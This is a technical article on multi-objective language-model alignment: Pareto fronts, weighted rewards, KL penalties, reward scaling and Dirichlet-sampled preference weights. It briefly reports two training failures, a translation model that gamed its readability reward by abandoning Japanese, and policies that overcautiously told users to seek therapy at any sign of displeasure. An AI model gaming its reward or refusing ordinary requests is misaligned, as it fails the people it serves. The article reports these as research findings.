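# Approximating the Pareto front in multi-objective alignment with Dirichlet-sampled preference weights

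## Several objectives, one model, and the set of best trade-offs

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model towards several conflicting goals, such as giving useful answers and avoiding harmful ones. No single model is best on every goal, so the aim is to map the best available trade-offs, which are called the Pareto front. A common method is to repeatedly draw random preference weights from a Dirichlet distribution during training. The weights are non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and set how much each goal counts, and the Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over all such weights. One model learns to answer according to whichever weights it receives, so changing them after training should move it along the front.

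### From preference pairs to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in every situation. A language model is a policy if the prompt counts as the situation and the complete answer as the action. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, unlike in the general setting, the answer does not determine the next prompt, and the reward arrives once, for the whole answer. Later rewards therefore usually don't need to be discounted against earlier ones. A policy's return, which is its average reward over the prompts, then measures how well it does on an objective.

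Nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness, so developers learn one from people's choices. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, learns from these preference pairs to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. Most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

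where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the gap counts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that adding the same amount to every answer's score on a given prompt changes none of the predictions, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers until it follows instructions. They then collect preference pairs and fit the reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely.

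In that last step, the training objective subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have drifted from those of the starting (reference) model. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model to increase its reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The choice of β varies between papers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used 0.2, but with different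 reward models, so the two values are not directly comparable.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model or sampling during training. In the exact solution to the penalised objective, each answer's probability is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible to compute. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward as β times the logarithm of (policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so that term cancels. The result is an ordinary classification loss on preference pairs that raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, relative to the reference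 model. The KL penalty is still present, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, because the loss includes the reference model.

### Why one reward is not enough

Everything so far assumes a single score per answer, which can hide conflicts between criteria. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives an example with two answers to the question "How to become a serial killer". One is more helpful because it is more complete and better organised, while the other is more harmless. Annotators who judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately can record both facts, but those who give a single overall verdict have to trade one against the other.

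Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured this conflict early. They gathered two sets of comparisons, one in which crowdworkers asked for help and picked the better answer, and one in which they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Irrelevant scores would have performed at chance, so the two goals were opposed on those prompts. Lee and colleagues found the same conflict when they ran newer reward models on answers from a model not yet optimised for either goal. The helpfulness and harmlessness models put a pair of answers in the same order only 26% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. The size of the conflict depends on the pair of objectives, and it was smaller for summarisation, where scores for quality and for faithfulness to the source agreed 44% of the time.

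The conflict affects what trained models write. At one stage of the Anthropic project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy when they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Refusing scores well on hostile prompts and is easier to learn than being useful. Their partial fix was to train on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which amounts to picking a different trade-off by hand.

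Bai and colleagues at Anthropic were fairly optimistic that one reward model could learn both helpfulness and harmlessness. Their reward models trained on a mixture of the two encouraged help where it was appropriate and polite refusal elsewhere, and larger models did better on both objectives. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models from the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and the mixed models often did worse than the single-objective ones. On one set of adversarial instruction-following questions, the harmlessness-only models averaged 65% accuracy, while the helpfulness-only and mixed models both averaged 21%. The paper also reports that, of the questions at least one single-objective model got right, the mixed models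 got right only 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This is a harsh comparison, since two single-objective models with opposite tendencies will between them get most questions right. The two papers' results may differ mainly because of model size, since Anthropic's models went up to 52 billion parameters.

Size would not solve the problem anyway, because even a perfect mixed reward model returns a single number and so sets one trade-off between help and harm for everyone. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) objects that this leaves engineers to choose the trade-off before training, and users can neither see nor change it. The alternative is to score each objective separately.

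### Dominance and the Pareto front

With separate scores, a policy π has one return per objective, J₁(π), …, J_M(π) for M objectives, and comparing policies takes more care.

- **Pareto dominance.** Policy π dominates policy π′ if J_m(π) ≥ J_m(π′) for every objective m, and J_k(π) > J_k(π′) for at least one objective k.
- **Pareto set.** A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it. The Pareto set contains all such policies.
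- **Pareto front.** The front contains the returns of the policies in the Pareto set, as points in a space with one axis per objective.

Without the strict inequality, two policies with identical returns would dominate each other, and both would drop out of the Pareto front. Usage of "front" varies slightly, and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) applies the term to the policies themselves. Dominance leaves many pairs of policies unranked, since each may do better on a different objective, and choosing between them requires outside information about what someone wants.

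Weak Pareto optimality is a looser condition that is also common. A policy is weakly Pareto-optimal if no available policy beats it on every objective at once. Suppose that harmlessness scores cannot exceed 1, and that two policies both reach 1. The first refuses flatly and scores 0.2 on helpfulness, while the second refuses, explains why and suggests something safer, and scores 0.6. The second dominates the first, so the first is not Pareto-optimal. It is still weakly Pareto-optimal, because no policy can beat it on harmlessness. Training that gives helpfulness a weight of zero favors neither policy, so Lee and colleagues claim only weak optimality for policies at such weights.

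The front in these definitions depends on which models are available. Rame and colleagues observe that a better starting model, algorithm or dataset could always push the returns outward, so nobody knows the true front for real systems. Researchers can instead compare fronts obtained with the same training procedure. The axes are reward-model scores, which approximate helpfulness and harmlessness and include any errors the reward models make.

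A toy case will help with the calculations that follow. Take one prompt, two objectives (helpfulness first, harmlessness second) and only three possible answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A, a full answer | 1 | 0 |
| B, a guarded partial answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C, a refusal | 0 | 1 |

If the model must always give the same answer, it has three possible policies. Helpfulness falls from A to B to C, while harmlessness rises, so none dominates another and all three are Pareto-optimal.

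The condition matters because language models normally sample their answers, and a policy that sometimes gives A and sometimes C earns an average of their scores. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* says that random policies can be strictly better than fixed ones when there are several objectives, so allowing them changes which policies are optimal. It adds that random policies are not always acceptable, because patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

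### Three ways to obtain many trade-offs

The most direct method trains a separate model for each choice of preference weights. Developers run ordinary RLHF on the weighted sum of the rewards, then repeat this with other weights until they have enough points to approximate the Pareto front. These per-weight policies are the usual standard of comparison because each one gets its own full training run. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reinforcement learning with a version of DPO and cut the computation to about a third, but every choice of weights still needs its own model. The weights must also be closely spaced, because small changes in them can change the resulting policy a lot.

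Rewarded soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, trains only one expert per objective, all from the same starting model. To get an intermediate trade-off, the user averages the experts' network parameters, for example 70% of the helpfulness expert's and 30% of the harmlessness expert's. Because neural networks are non-linear, it is not obvious that this should work, and the method rests on two working hypotheses. The first is that, on each objective, the averaged network scores at least as high as the average of the experts' scores taken with the same weights. The second is that the averaged networks are Pareto-optimal. Both depend on the shared starting point, which keeps the experts' parameters close together; experts trained from scratch do not average well. In tests on two summarisation datasets with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the soups' front was slightly worse than that of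 policies trained separately for each weighting on one dataset and slightly better on the other. The method does not optimise the intermediate models directly, so their quality depends on how well the two hypotheses hold.

A conditioned policy is one model that takes the preference weights as an input. Lee and colleagues write the weights into the prompt as plain text ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and reward the model according to them. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, their model lists animals if all the weight is on helpfulness, adds advice to check local laws and licences if the weights are equal, and refuses if all the weight is on harmlessness. A model could learn to ignore the weights and give the same answer whatever they are. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) works against this by training the model to give recognisably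 different answers for different weights.

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues reported how much computing each approach needed to trade off harmlessness against helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. They used the same 7-billion-parameter base model and type of GPU for every approach.

| Approach | Training runs | GPU hours | What one more trade-off takes |
|---|---|---|---|
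| Per-weight policies | 11 | 101.94 | another training run |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.53 | a new average of the parameters |
| Conditioned policy | 1 | 8.95 | a new prompt |

The first two rows both work out to about 9.3 hours per run, and the third is close to that, so total training time is roughly proportional to the number of runs. That number grows quickly when each choice of weights needs its own policy. With weights in steps of one tenth, two objectives require 11 runs and three require 66. For three objectives, soups would need three runs and a conditioned policy would still need one. Two other single-model methods in the same comparison took about 20 hours each, though, because they use extra training stages or epochs.

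Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, doubt that preference weights are the right input, because users seldom state any and it is hard to say what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. This is a fair objection to asking people for numbers, but it is weaker where someone can try the settings first. Rame and colleagues, for instance, sample many weights, run the resulting models on validation prompts, and keep the setting that scores best by the user's own measure.

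### The recipe

With a conditioned policy and a Dirichlet distribution, the whole procedure has four steps, and training repeats the first three many times.

1. **Draw weights.** For each prompt in a batch, draw preference weights at random from the Dirichlet distribution and put them in the model's input.
2. **Add up the rewards.** Let the model answer, score the answer with every reward model, multiply each score by its weight and sum the products.
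3. **Update the model.** Use PPO or a similar algorithm to make answers with a high total more likely under those weights, with the KL penalty holding the model near its reference.
4. **Sweep the weights.** After training, step through a fixed grid such as (0, 1), (0.1, 0.9), …, (1, 0). At each setting, have the model answer a set of test prompts, average each reward separately, and plot the averages as one point. The points that no other point dominates form the approximate front.

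## What a weighted sum of rewards selects

Step 2 of the recipe turns several rewards into one number. For an answer y to a prompt x, with rewards r₁, …, r_M and preference weights w = (w₁, …, w_M), that number is the weighted sum

r_w(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_M r_M(x, y)

The weighted sum is the linear kind of scalarisation, a scalarisation being any rule that turns several rewards or returns into one number to optimise. Averaging it over the prompts and the policy's answers gives the policy's scalarised return:

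J_w(π) = w₁J₁(π) + … + w_M J_M(π)

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so weighting each answer's rewards gives the same result as weighting the final returns. An ordinary RLHF pipeline can therefore maximise J_w using a single weighted reward for each answer, without computing the separate returns. This equivalence generally fails for rules that involve a minimum or a maximum.

### Why the winner is Pareto-optimal

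If every weight is positive, a policy π with the highest scalarised return of all available policies is Pareto-optimal. If another available policy π′ dominated π, then J_m(π′) − J_m(π) would be at least zero for every objective and above zero for at least one. The weighted sum of these differences would be above zero, so π′ would have a higher scalarised return than π, which contradicts the choice of π.

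The argument fails when a weight is zero. If π′ improves on π only in an objective with weight zero, multiplying by the weight removes the improvement from the sum and the two policies tie, as the two refusals in the earlier example do at weights (0, 1). But π is still weakly optimal, because the weights sum to 1 and at least one must be positive, so a policy that beat π on every objective would also have a higher total. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) gives the same short proof for the engine controller of a heavy hybrid truck. The proof doesn't rely on any facts about language models or how policies work.

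Training rarely finds the exact maximum, so the guarantee is loose for any objective with a small positive weight. If π falls short of the best scalarised return by ε, another policy may score up to ε/w_k higher on objective k without scoring lower on the others. With ε = 0.02, this limit is 0.04 when the weight is 0.5, but 0.4 when the weight is 0.05.

### The line that slides outward

With two objectives, each policy is a point on a plot, with helpfulness (J₁) on the horizontal axis and harmlessness (J₂) on the vertical axis. All points with the same scalarised return c lie on the line w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ = c, whose slope is −w₁/w₂. Increasing c moves the line up and to the right without changing its slope. The weights select the policy or policies where the line last touches the set of achievable returns.

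The slope is the rate at which the weighted sum trades harmlessness for helpfulness. At weights (0.7, 0.3) it is −7/3, so losing 7 points of harmlessness and gaining 3 of helpfulness leaves the sum unchanged. At (0, 1) the line is horizontal and can lie along a flat top edge of the set, where the two refusals are.

In the three-answer example, the expected rewards of policies that sample their answers fill a triangle with corners at A (1, 0), B (0.4, 0.4) and C (0, 1). With weights (0.7, 0.3), the line of constant scalarised return last touches the triangle at A as it moves outward. With equal weights, it last touches the triangle along the whole edge from A to C. Always answering fully, always refusing and tossing a coin between the two then all have a scalarised return of 0.5, so equal weights don't determine which of them is selected. Changing the weights to (0.51, 0.49) is enough to select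 A.

A supported point is a point on the front that maximises the weighted sum for some weights. The proof shows that, with positive weights, every point that maximises the sum is on the front. But some points on the front are unsupported, such as B, which totals 0.4 whatever the weights, while at least one of A and C always totals 0.5 or more (see "Why a weighted sum can miss parts of the front").

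### What the KL penalty changes

Real training also includes the KL penalty. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

Σ_y π(y) [ r_w(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

where π_ref is the reference model. The exact solution that DPO relies on applies here too, with r_w as the reward:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r_w(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r_w(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives r_w(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put this into the first expression and the reference model cancels, leaving

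β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimum. People often call it an exponentially tilted version of the reference model.

The three-answer example uses β = 0.25 and a reference model that gives each answer a probability of one third. The factors of one third cancel in the rescaling.

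| Answer | Total at (0.5, 0.5) | exp(total/β) | Probability | Total at (0.7, 0.3) | exp(total/β) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 7.389 | 0.3745 | 0.7 | 16.445 | 0.6653 |
| B | 0.4 | 4.953 | 0.2510 | 0.4 | 4.953 | 0.2004 |
| C | 0.5 | 7.389 | 0.3745 | 0.3 | 3.320 | 0.1343 |

With equal weights, the helpfulness return is 0.3745 + 0.4 × 0.2510 ≈ 0.475, and the harmlessness return is the same by symmetry. Both are only slightly above the reference model's returns of 0.467. With weights (0.7, 0.3), the returns are about 0.745 for helpfulness and 0.214 for harmlessness.

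Tossing a coin between A and C earns (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.475, 0.475). This looks like a counterexample to the proof, but training no longer maximises the plain returns. Because the weights sum to 1, the penalty can go inside the sum:

J_w(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_m w_m [ J_m(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

The proof applies to the penalised returns in the brackets. The coin toss never gives B, which puts it far from the reference model. Its penalty is therefore 0.101, and its penalised returns are 0.399 each. The tilted policy's penalty is only 0.004, which leaves 0.471.

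*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) uses penalised returns of this kind and gets a stronger guarantee. Each choice of weights has a single optimal policy, so the tie at equal weights disappears, and that policy is Pareto-optimal even when a weight is zero. The guarantee doesn't apply to the usual plots, though, because they show returns without the penalty. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by treating low divergence as another objective, and they also plot each reward against divergence.

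A smaller β brings the plain scalarised return closer to its maximum. With weights (0.7, 0.3), the shortfall is 0.114 at β = 0.25 and less than 0.001 at β = 0.05. But at β = 0.05 the returns are (0.998, 0.001), so the model almost always gives the full answer and gets almost no reward for harmlessness.

The tilt also splits into one factor per objective, since exp(w₁r₁/β + w₂r₂/β) = exp(w₁r₁/β) · exp(w₂r₂/β). One can therefore build the optimum for any weights from single-objective experts trained with the same β and reference model, by raising each expert's probability for an answer to the power of its weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling. Multi-Objective Decoding, one of the methods Lee and colleagues review, mixes experts' predictions in roughly this way during generation. The identity is exact for whole answers but only approximate token by token, and every expert has to run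 at every step.

### Weights need a common scale

An exchange rate between two rewards depends on how large a point of each one is. Suppose a different helpfulness model scores A, B and C at 10, 4 and 0, while harmlessness still runs from 0 to 1. At equal weights the totals are 5, 2.2 and 0.5, and A wins easily. Measured in the old units, the user asked for (0.5, 0.5) and got (0.91, 0.09). In general, if reward m is s_m times too large, a requested weight w_m acts like

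w_m s_m / (w₁s₁ + … + w_M s_M)

Without a penalty, A now wins whenever the weight on helpfulness exceeds 1/11. If the weights are swept in steps of one tenth, A wins at ten of the eleven settings, and C wins only at (0, 1). The KL penalty doesn't help. At equal weights and β = 0.25, the tilted policy gives A more than 99.99% of the time.

Adding a constant to a reward still has no effect, because the constant cancels in the rescaling. Multiplying all the rewards by the same factor keeps the exchange rate but has the same effect as dividing β by that factor, so β, too, is hard to interpret without knowing the reward scale.

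Mismatched scales can ruin real training runs. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) studies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one by its advantage, which is its total reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The paper proves that rewards with a larger spread correlate more strongly with the advantage. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, its formula gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost nothing about the first.

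They then trained small models to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. One Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its outputs was in plain English and scored 0.99 for readability. Its average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its average accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a judge model chose its translations over the untrained model's only 36% of the time.

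Dividing by the spread of the total, as GRPO already does, can't fix this. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that this step changes the size of the update but leaves the relative weights of the rewards as they were. The correction has to act on each reward separately, before the weighting. Here is what three such corrections do to the mismatched example at equal weights, treating A, B and C as the sampled group:

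| Treatment of each reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Fixed rescaling to 0–1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Standardising within the group | 0.08 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| Ranks, from 2 down to −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fixed rescaling subtracts a reward's lowest value and divides by its range, using the same two constants throughout training. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) scales its rewards to roughly 0–1 this way. Fixed rescaling restores the original totals exactly, but it requires knowing the range beforehand, and a reward model's scores usually have no built-in limits. A single extreme score can widen the range, so that rescaling shrinks the differences between ordinary scores.

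Standardising within the group needs no such knowledge. Ichihara and colleagues subtract each reward's group average and divide by its group standard deviation before adding, so the reward model's scale no longer affects the total. With this change the Llama model's accuracy and readability both rose slightly, to 0.66 and 0.69, and the judge preferred its translations 69% of the time. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) favour the same step for a different reason. Suppose a group contains two answers, each graded on two pass/fail tests, and one answer fails both. Standardising the total gives the other answer an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both. If each test is standardised before adding, that answer gets 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both.

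Rownak and colleagues object that this replaces the weights the user asked for. Dividing reward i by its group spread s_i turns w_i into a multiple of w_i/s_i, and the spread changes with the prompt and the policy. For example, if the sampled answers to a harmless question have a helpfulness spread of 0.3 and a harmlessness spread of 0.02, equal weights act like 0.06 on helpfulness and 0.94 on harmlessness, so the model trains mostly on differences that hardly matter. If the answers tie exactly on harmlessness, that objective contributes nothing, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) notes. When the spreads all differ, only weights at the corners of the simplex (the set of all possible preference weights) stay unchanged.

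The disagreement is mostly about where the rewards come from. Rownak and colleagues start from costs already divided by fixed engineering constants, so their weights have a meaning worth preserving. Weights on raw scores from two unrelated reward models have no such meaning, and standardising those scores is much better than leaving them alone. However, standardising has a real drawback for tracing a Pareto front. If the effective weights differ between prompts, the policy may give up a lot of harmlessness for a little helpfulness on one prompt, and a lot of helpfulness for a little harmlessness on another. Reversing both choices would improve both averages, so the optimality proof no longer holds. Using constants measured once, say on the reference model's answers, avoids this problem.

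Converting rewards to ranks discards the most information. *GOPO* (2026) gives the best answer in a group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them, so five answers get 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. It does this for a single reward, so only the order of the answers counts. Ignoring the size of the differences is a more serious problem with several rewards. In the table, all three answers tie at zero, and they would still tie whether B scored 0.9 or 0.1 on both objectives in the original units, so weighted ranks can't distinguish an excellent compromise from a terrible one.

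A common scale also doesn't guarantee that the weights will have the expected effect. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, models often maximise it regardless of its weight. They recommend giving the easy reward only when the hard one passes a threshold.

### Weighting rewards, losses or labels

Methods based on DPO also speak of weighting objectives, but the weights can enter at three different places, and the resulting models differ.

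Zhou and colleagues weight the rewards, even though they train with a classification loss. Their method, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), starts from the tilted optimum. As in DPO, the gap in (weighted) reward between two answers equals β times the gap in log(π/π_ref). Subtracting the other objectives' weighted gaps, which come from reward models, leaves w_k times the gap in reward k. Dividing by w_k gives the gap that the Bradley–Terry model needs:

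P(answer 1 beats answer 2 on k) = σ( [ β Δlog(π/π_ref) − Σ_{j≠k} w_j Δr_j ] / w_k )

where Δ means answer 1 minus answer 2 and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Fitting this to the preference pairs for objective k leads, in theory, to the same tilted policy as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum.

*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) weights the losses rather than the rewards. Each objective has its own labels and its own DPO-style loss, and training minimises w₁L₁ + … + w_M L_M, with the weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The optimality proof still works, but here it shows that no other model has a lower loss on every objective. A low loss means the model predicts the annotators' choices well, which is not the same as a high return.

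Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and answer 1 leads by 5 points on helpfulness but trails by 1 on harmlessness. Annotators then pick it 99.3% of the time for helpfulness and 26.9% of the time for harmlessness. Weighting the rewards equally gives an average gap of 2, which corresponds to an 88% preference for answer 1. Weighting the losses equally averages the two percentages and gives 63%. A large lead on one objective counts for much less when the losses are weighted, because a percentage cannot go above 100. Zhou and colleagues included a loss-weighted version of DPO among their baselines, and MODPO consistently produced better fronts on their safety task with simulated feedback. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of learning from two noisy sets of preference pairs at once.

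Gupta and colleagues use the weights to choose the label. As Lee and colleagues describe the method, the model writes two answers, the one with the higher weighted sum becomes the chosen answer, and the model trains on the pair with the standard DPO loss. The label depends only on which total is higher. In the original example, the label switches between A and B when the weight on helpfulness passes 0.4, between A and C at 0.5, and between B and C at 0.6. Every helpfulness weight above 0.6 produces the same three labels, so the model gets no signal from this prompt to treat (0.65, 0.35) differently from (0.95, 0.05). Finer control has to come from other prompts, where the labels switch at other weights.

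Labels also depend on how the rewards are scaled. When helpfulness is stretched to 10 units, the helpfulness weight at which the label switches between A and C moves from 0.5 to 0.09, which is why Gupta and colleagues rescale the rewards first. Lee and colleagues add that the model's own answers must already differ on both objectives. If one of the two sampled answers is better on both, it gets the higher total whatever the weights are, so the label never changes.

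## The Dirichlet distribution over preference weights

Step 1 of the recipe draws preference weights at random, so the distribution behind the draws determines which trade-offs the model practises and how often. A Dirichlet distribution, written Dir(α), has one positive parameter per objective, α₁, …, α_M. Its density at the weights w is

p(w) = Γ(α₁ + … + α_M) / (Γ(α₁) ⋯ Γ(α_M)) × w₁^(α₁−1) ⋯ w_M^(α_M−1)

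Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers (Γ(n) = (n−1)! for positive whole numbers). The fraction in front makes the density's total probability equal 1, and the powers determine its shape. If α_m is below 1, the exponent of w_m is negative and the density grows without limit as w_m approaches zero. If α_m is above 1, the density falls to zero as w_m does. If every parameter is 1, the powers all equal 1 and the density is the same everywhere on the simplex.

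Writing A for the sum of the parameters, the first two moments are

mean of w_m = α_m / A

variance of w_m = mean × (1 − mean) / (A + 1)

Multiplying every parameter by the same number therefore leaves the means alone and changes only the spread. With equal parameters, every mean is 1/M.

One can sample the weights by drawing a number g_m for each objective from a gamma distribution with shape α_m and scale 1, then dividing each g_m by the sum of them all. When α_m is 1, the gamma draw is −ln(u), with u uniform between 0 and 1. For example, u values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.693, 1.609 and 0.105, which sum to 2.408, so the weights are about (0.29, 0.67, 0.04). Dividing the uniform numbers themselves by their sum, without taking logarithms, doesn't give uniformly distributed weights. With two objectives, it puts the first weight between 0.4 and 0.6 a third of the time instead of a fifth.

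### Three concentrations with two objectives

With two objectives, w₂ is 1 − w₁, and w₁ follows a Beta distribution with parameters α₁ and α₂. The table compares three symmetric cases.

| | Dir(0.5, 0.5) | Dir(1, 1) | Dir(5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density at w₁ = 0.5 | 0.64 | 1 | 2.46 |
| Standard deviation of w₁ | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Chance that w₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
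| Chance that w₁ is below 0.1 or above 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

You can check these probabilities with a calculator. For Dir(0.5, 0.5), the probability that w₁ is below x is (2/π) arcsin(√x). For Dir(5, 5), it is the probability of at least five heads in nine tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x.

The average weights are (0.5, 0.5) in all three cases, but the training is very different. Out of 1,000 draws, about 410 give one objective a weight below 0.1 under Dir(0.5, 0.5), compared with about 2 under Dir(5, 5). Training with Dir(5, 5) therefore hardly ever teaches the model to answer someone who cares about only one objective. Lee and colleagues trained with both and found that the better choice depends on the pair of objectives (see "Choosing the concentration, or letting training choose it").

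### Where the practice comes from

Dirichlet draws came to language models from earlier work on image recognition, fairness and regression. In *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2020) trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of a second network. The hypernetwork took preference weights as input, and the second network did the task. At each training step, they drew new weights from a Dirichlet distribution, fed them to the hypernetwork and used them to combine the losses. They set every Dirichlet parameter to 0.2 in their main experiments because it worked well across tasks. With two objectives, this low value gives one objective more than 90% of the weight in 67% of draws, while only about 6% of draws give each objective between 40% and 60%.

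The hypernetwork had roughly 100 times as many parameters as an ordinary network for the same task. Ruchte and Grabocka (2021), in *Scalable Pareto Front Approximation for Deep Multi-Objective Learning*, replaced it with COSMOS, a method that feeds the weights into a single network along with the data, much as a conditioned policy receives them in its prompt. They still drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution but tuned its parameters, using 0.5 for most of their fairness data, 1.2 for images of overlapping digits or clothes, and 1 for celebrity faces. *Improving Pareto Front Learning via Multi-Sample Hypernetworks* (2022) returned to the hypernetwork and drew several weight vectors per step, so that the resulting networks could be compared with each other during training.

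Ren and colleagues applied the COSMOS design, including its Dirichlet draws, to language models. Gupta and colleagues instead followed Conditional Language Policy, a 2024 method for steering one language model between objectives.

### More objectives leave the corners empty

Two objectives give a misleading picture of uniform sampling. The part of the simplex where w_m exceeds a threshold t is a copy of the whole simplex, shrunk by a factor of 1 − t along each of its M − 1 dimensions. Under uniform sampling, the chance of landing there is therefore (1 − t)^(M−1). Only one weight at a time can exceed 0.9, so the chance that any of them does is M × 0.1^(M−1). Here is that chance next to the same figure for two lower concentrations:

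| Objectives | Every parameter 1 (uniform) | Every parameter 0.5 | Every parameter 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.00000001 | 0.00009 | 0.02 |

Under uniform sampling, the average largest weight also falls as the number of objectives grows, from 0.75 with two objectives to 0.61 with three, 0.46 with five and 0.29 with ten.

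Gupta and colleagues use batches of 128 prompts and draw new weights for each prompt. With two objectives and uniform sampling, about 26 prompts per batch get weights near a corner. With five objectives, such a prompt would appear once in 16 batches, and one near any particular corner would appear once in 78. The model would train almost entirely on rewards that mix several objectives, so its answers with all the weight on harmlessness would be mostly extrapolated from mixed weights. A sweep of the weights also starts and ends at the corners, so the extreme points of the plotted front would come from the weights the model trained on least.

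A conditioned policy can apply what it learns at one weight setting to nearby settings, which makes the problem less severe. Navon and colleagues tested this on a robotics dataset with seven objectives. They trained on an evenly spaced grid of weights, then evaluated on a shifted grid whose points lay as far as possible from the training ones. The hypervolume, a measure of a front's quality (see "How the quality of an approximated front is judged"), fell only from 0.7337 to 0.7336. This suggests that gaps between training weights do little harm, but it is weaker evidence about corners that lie beyond almost all the training weights.

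Lowering the parameters moves more draws back toward the corners. With five objectives and every parameter at 0.2, about as many draws fall near the corners as with two objectives under uniform sampling. However, balanced requests become rare. On average, about two of the five weights in a draw are below 0.01, so the model is seldom trained to serve all five objectives at once.

### Unequal parameters

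The parameters don't have to be equal. Their proportions set the average weights, and their total sets how tightly the draws cluster around that average. Dir(8, 2) and Dir(0.8, 0.2) both have average weights of (0.8, 0.2), but the first weight exceeds 0.9 in 23% of draws from Dir(8, 2) and in 59% of draws from Dir(0.8, 0.2). The first weight also falls below 0.1 in 4% of draws from Dir(0.8, 0.2), but almost never in draws from Dir(8, 2).

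A developer who expects most users to favour the first objective could use either distribution to train more on weights that favour it. This changes how often the model trains on a given setting, but not the reward it is trained to maximise there. At weights (0.5, 0.5), the reward is half the first objective's score plus half the second's, whichever distribution produced the weights.

Lowering α₁ makes the first weight smaller on average, which is easy to get backwards. On one fairness dataset, Ruchte and Grabocka lowered α₁ from 0.5 to 0.1 to sample more near the corner for cross-entropy, the loss that measures prediction errors. The first weight averages only 0.17 in Dir(0.1, 0.5), so the setting does what they intended only if cross-entropy is the second objective. Their paper names it first, so either the code uses the other order or the change had the opposite effect.

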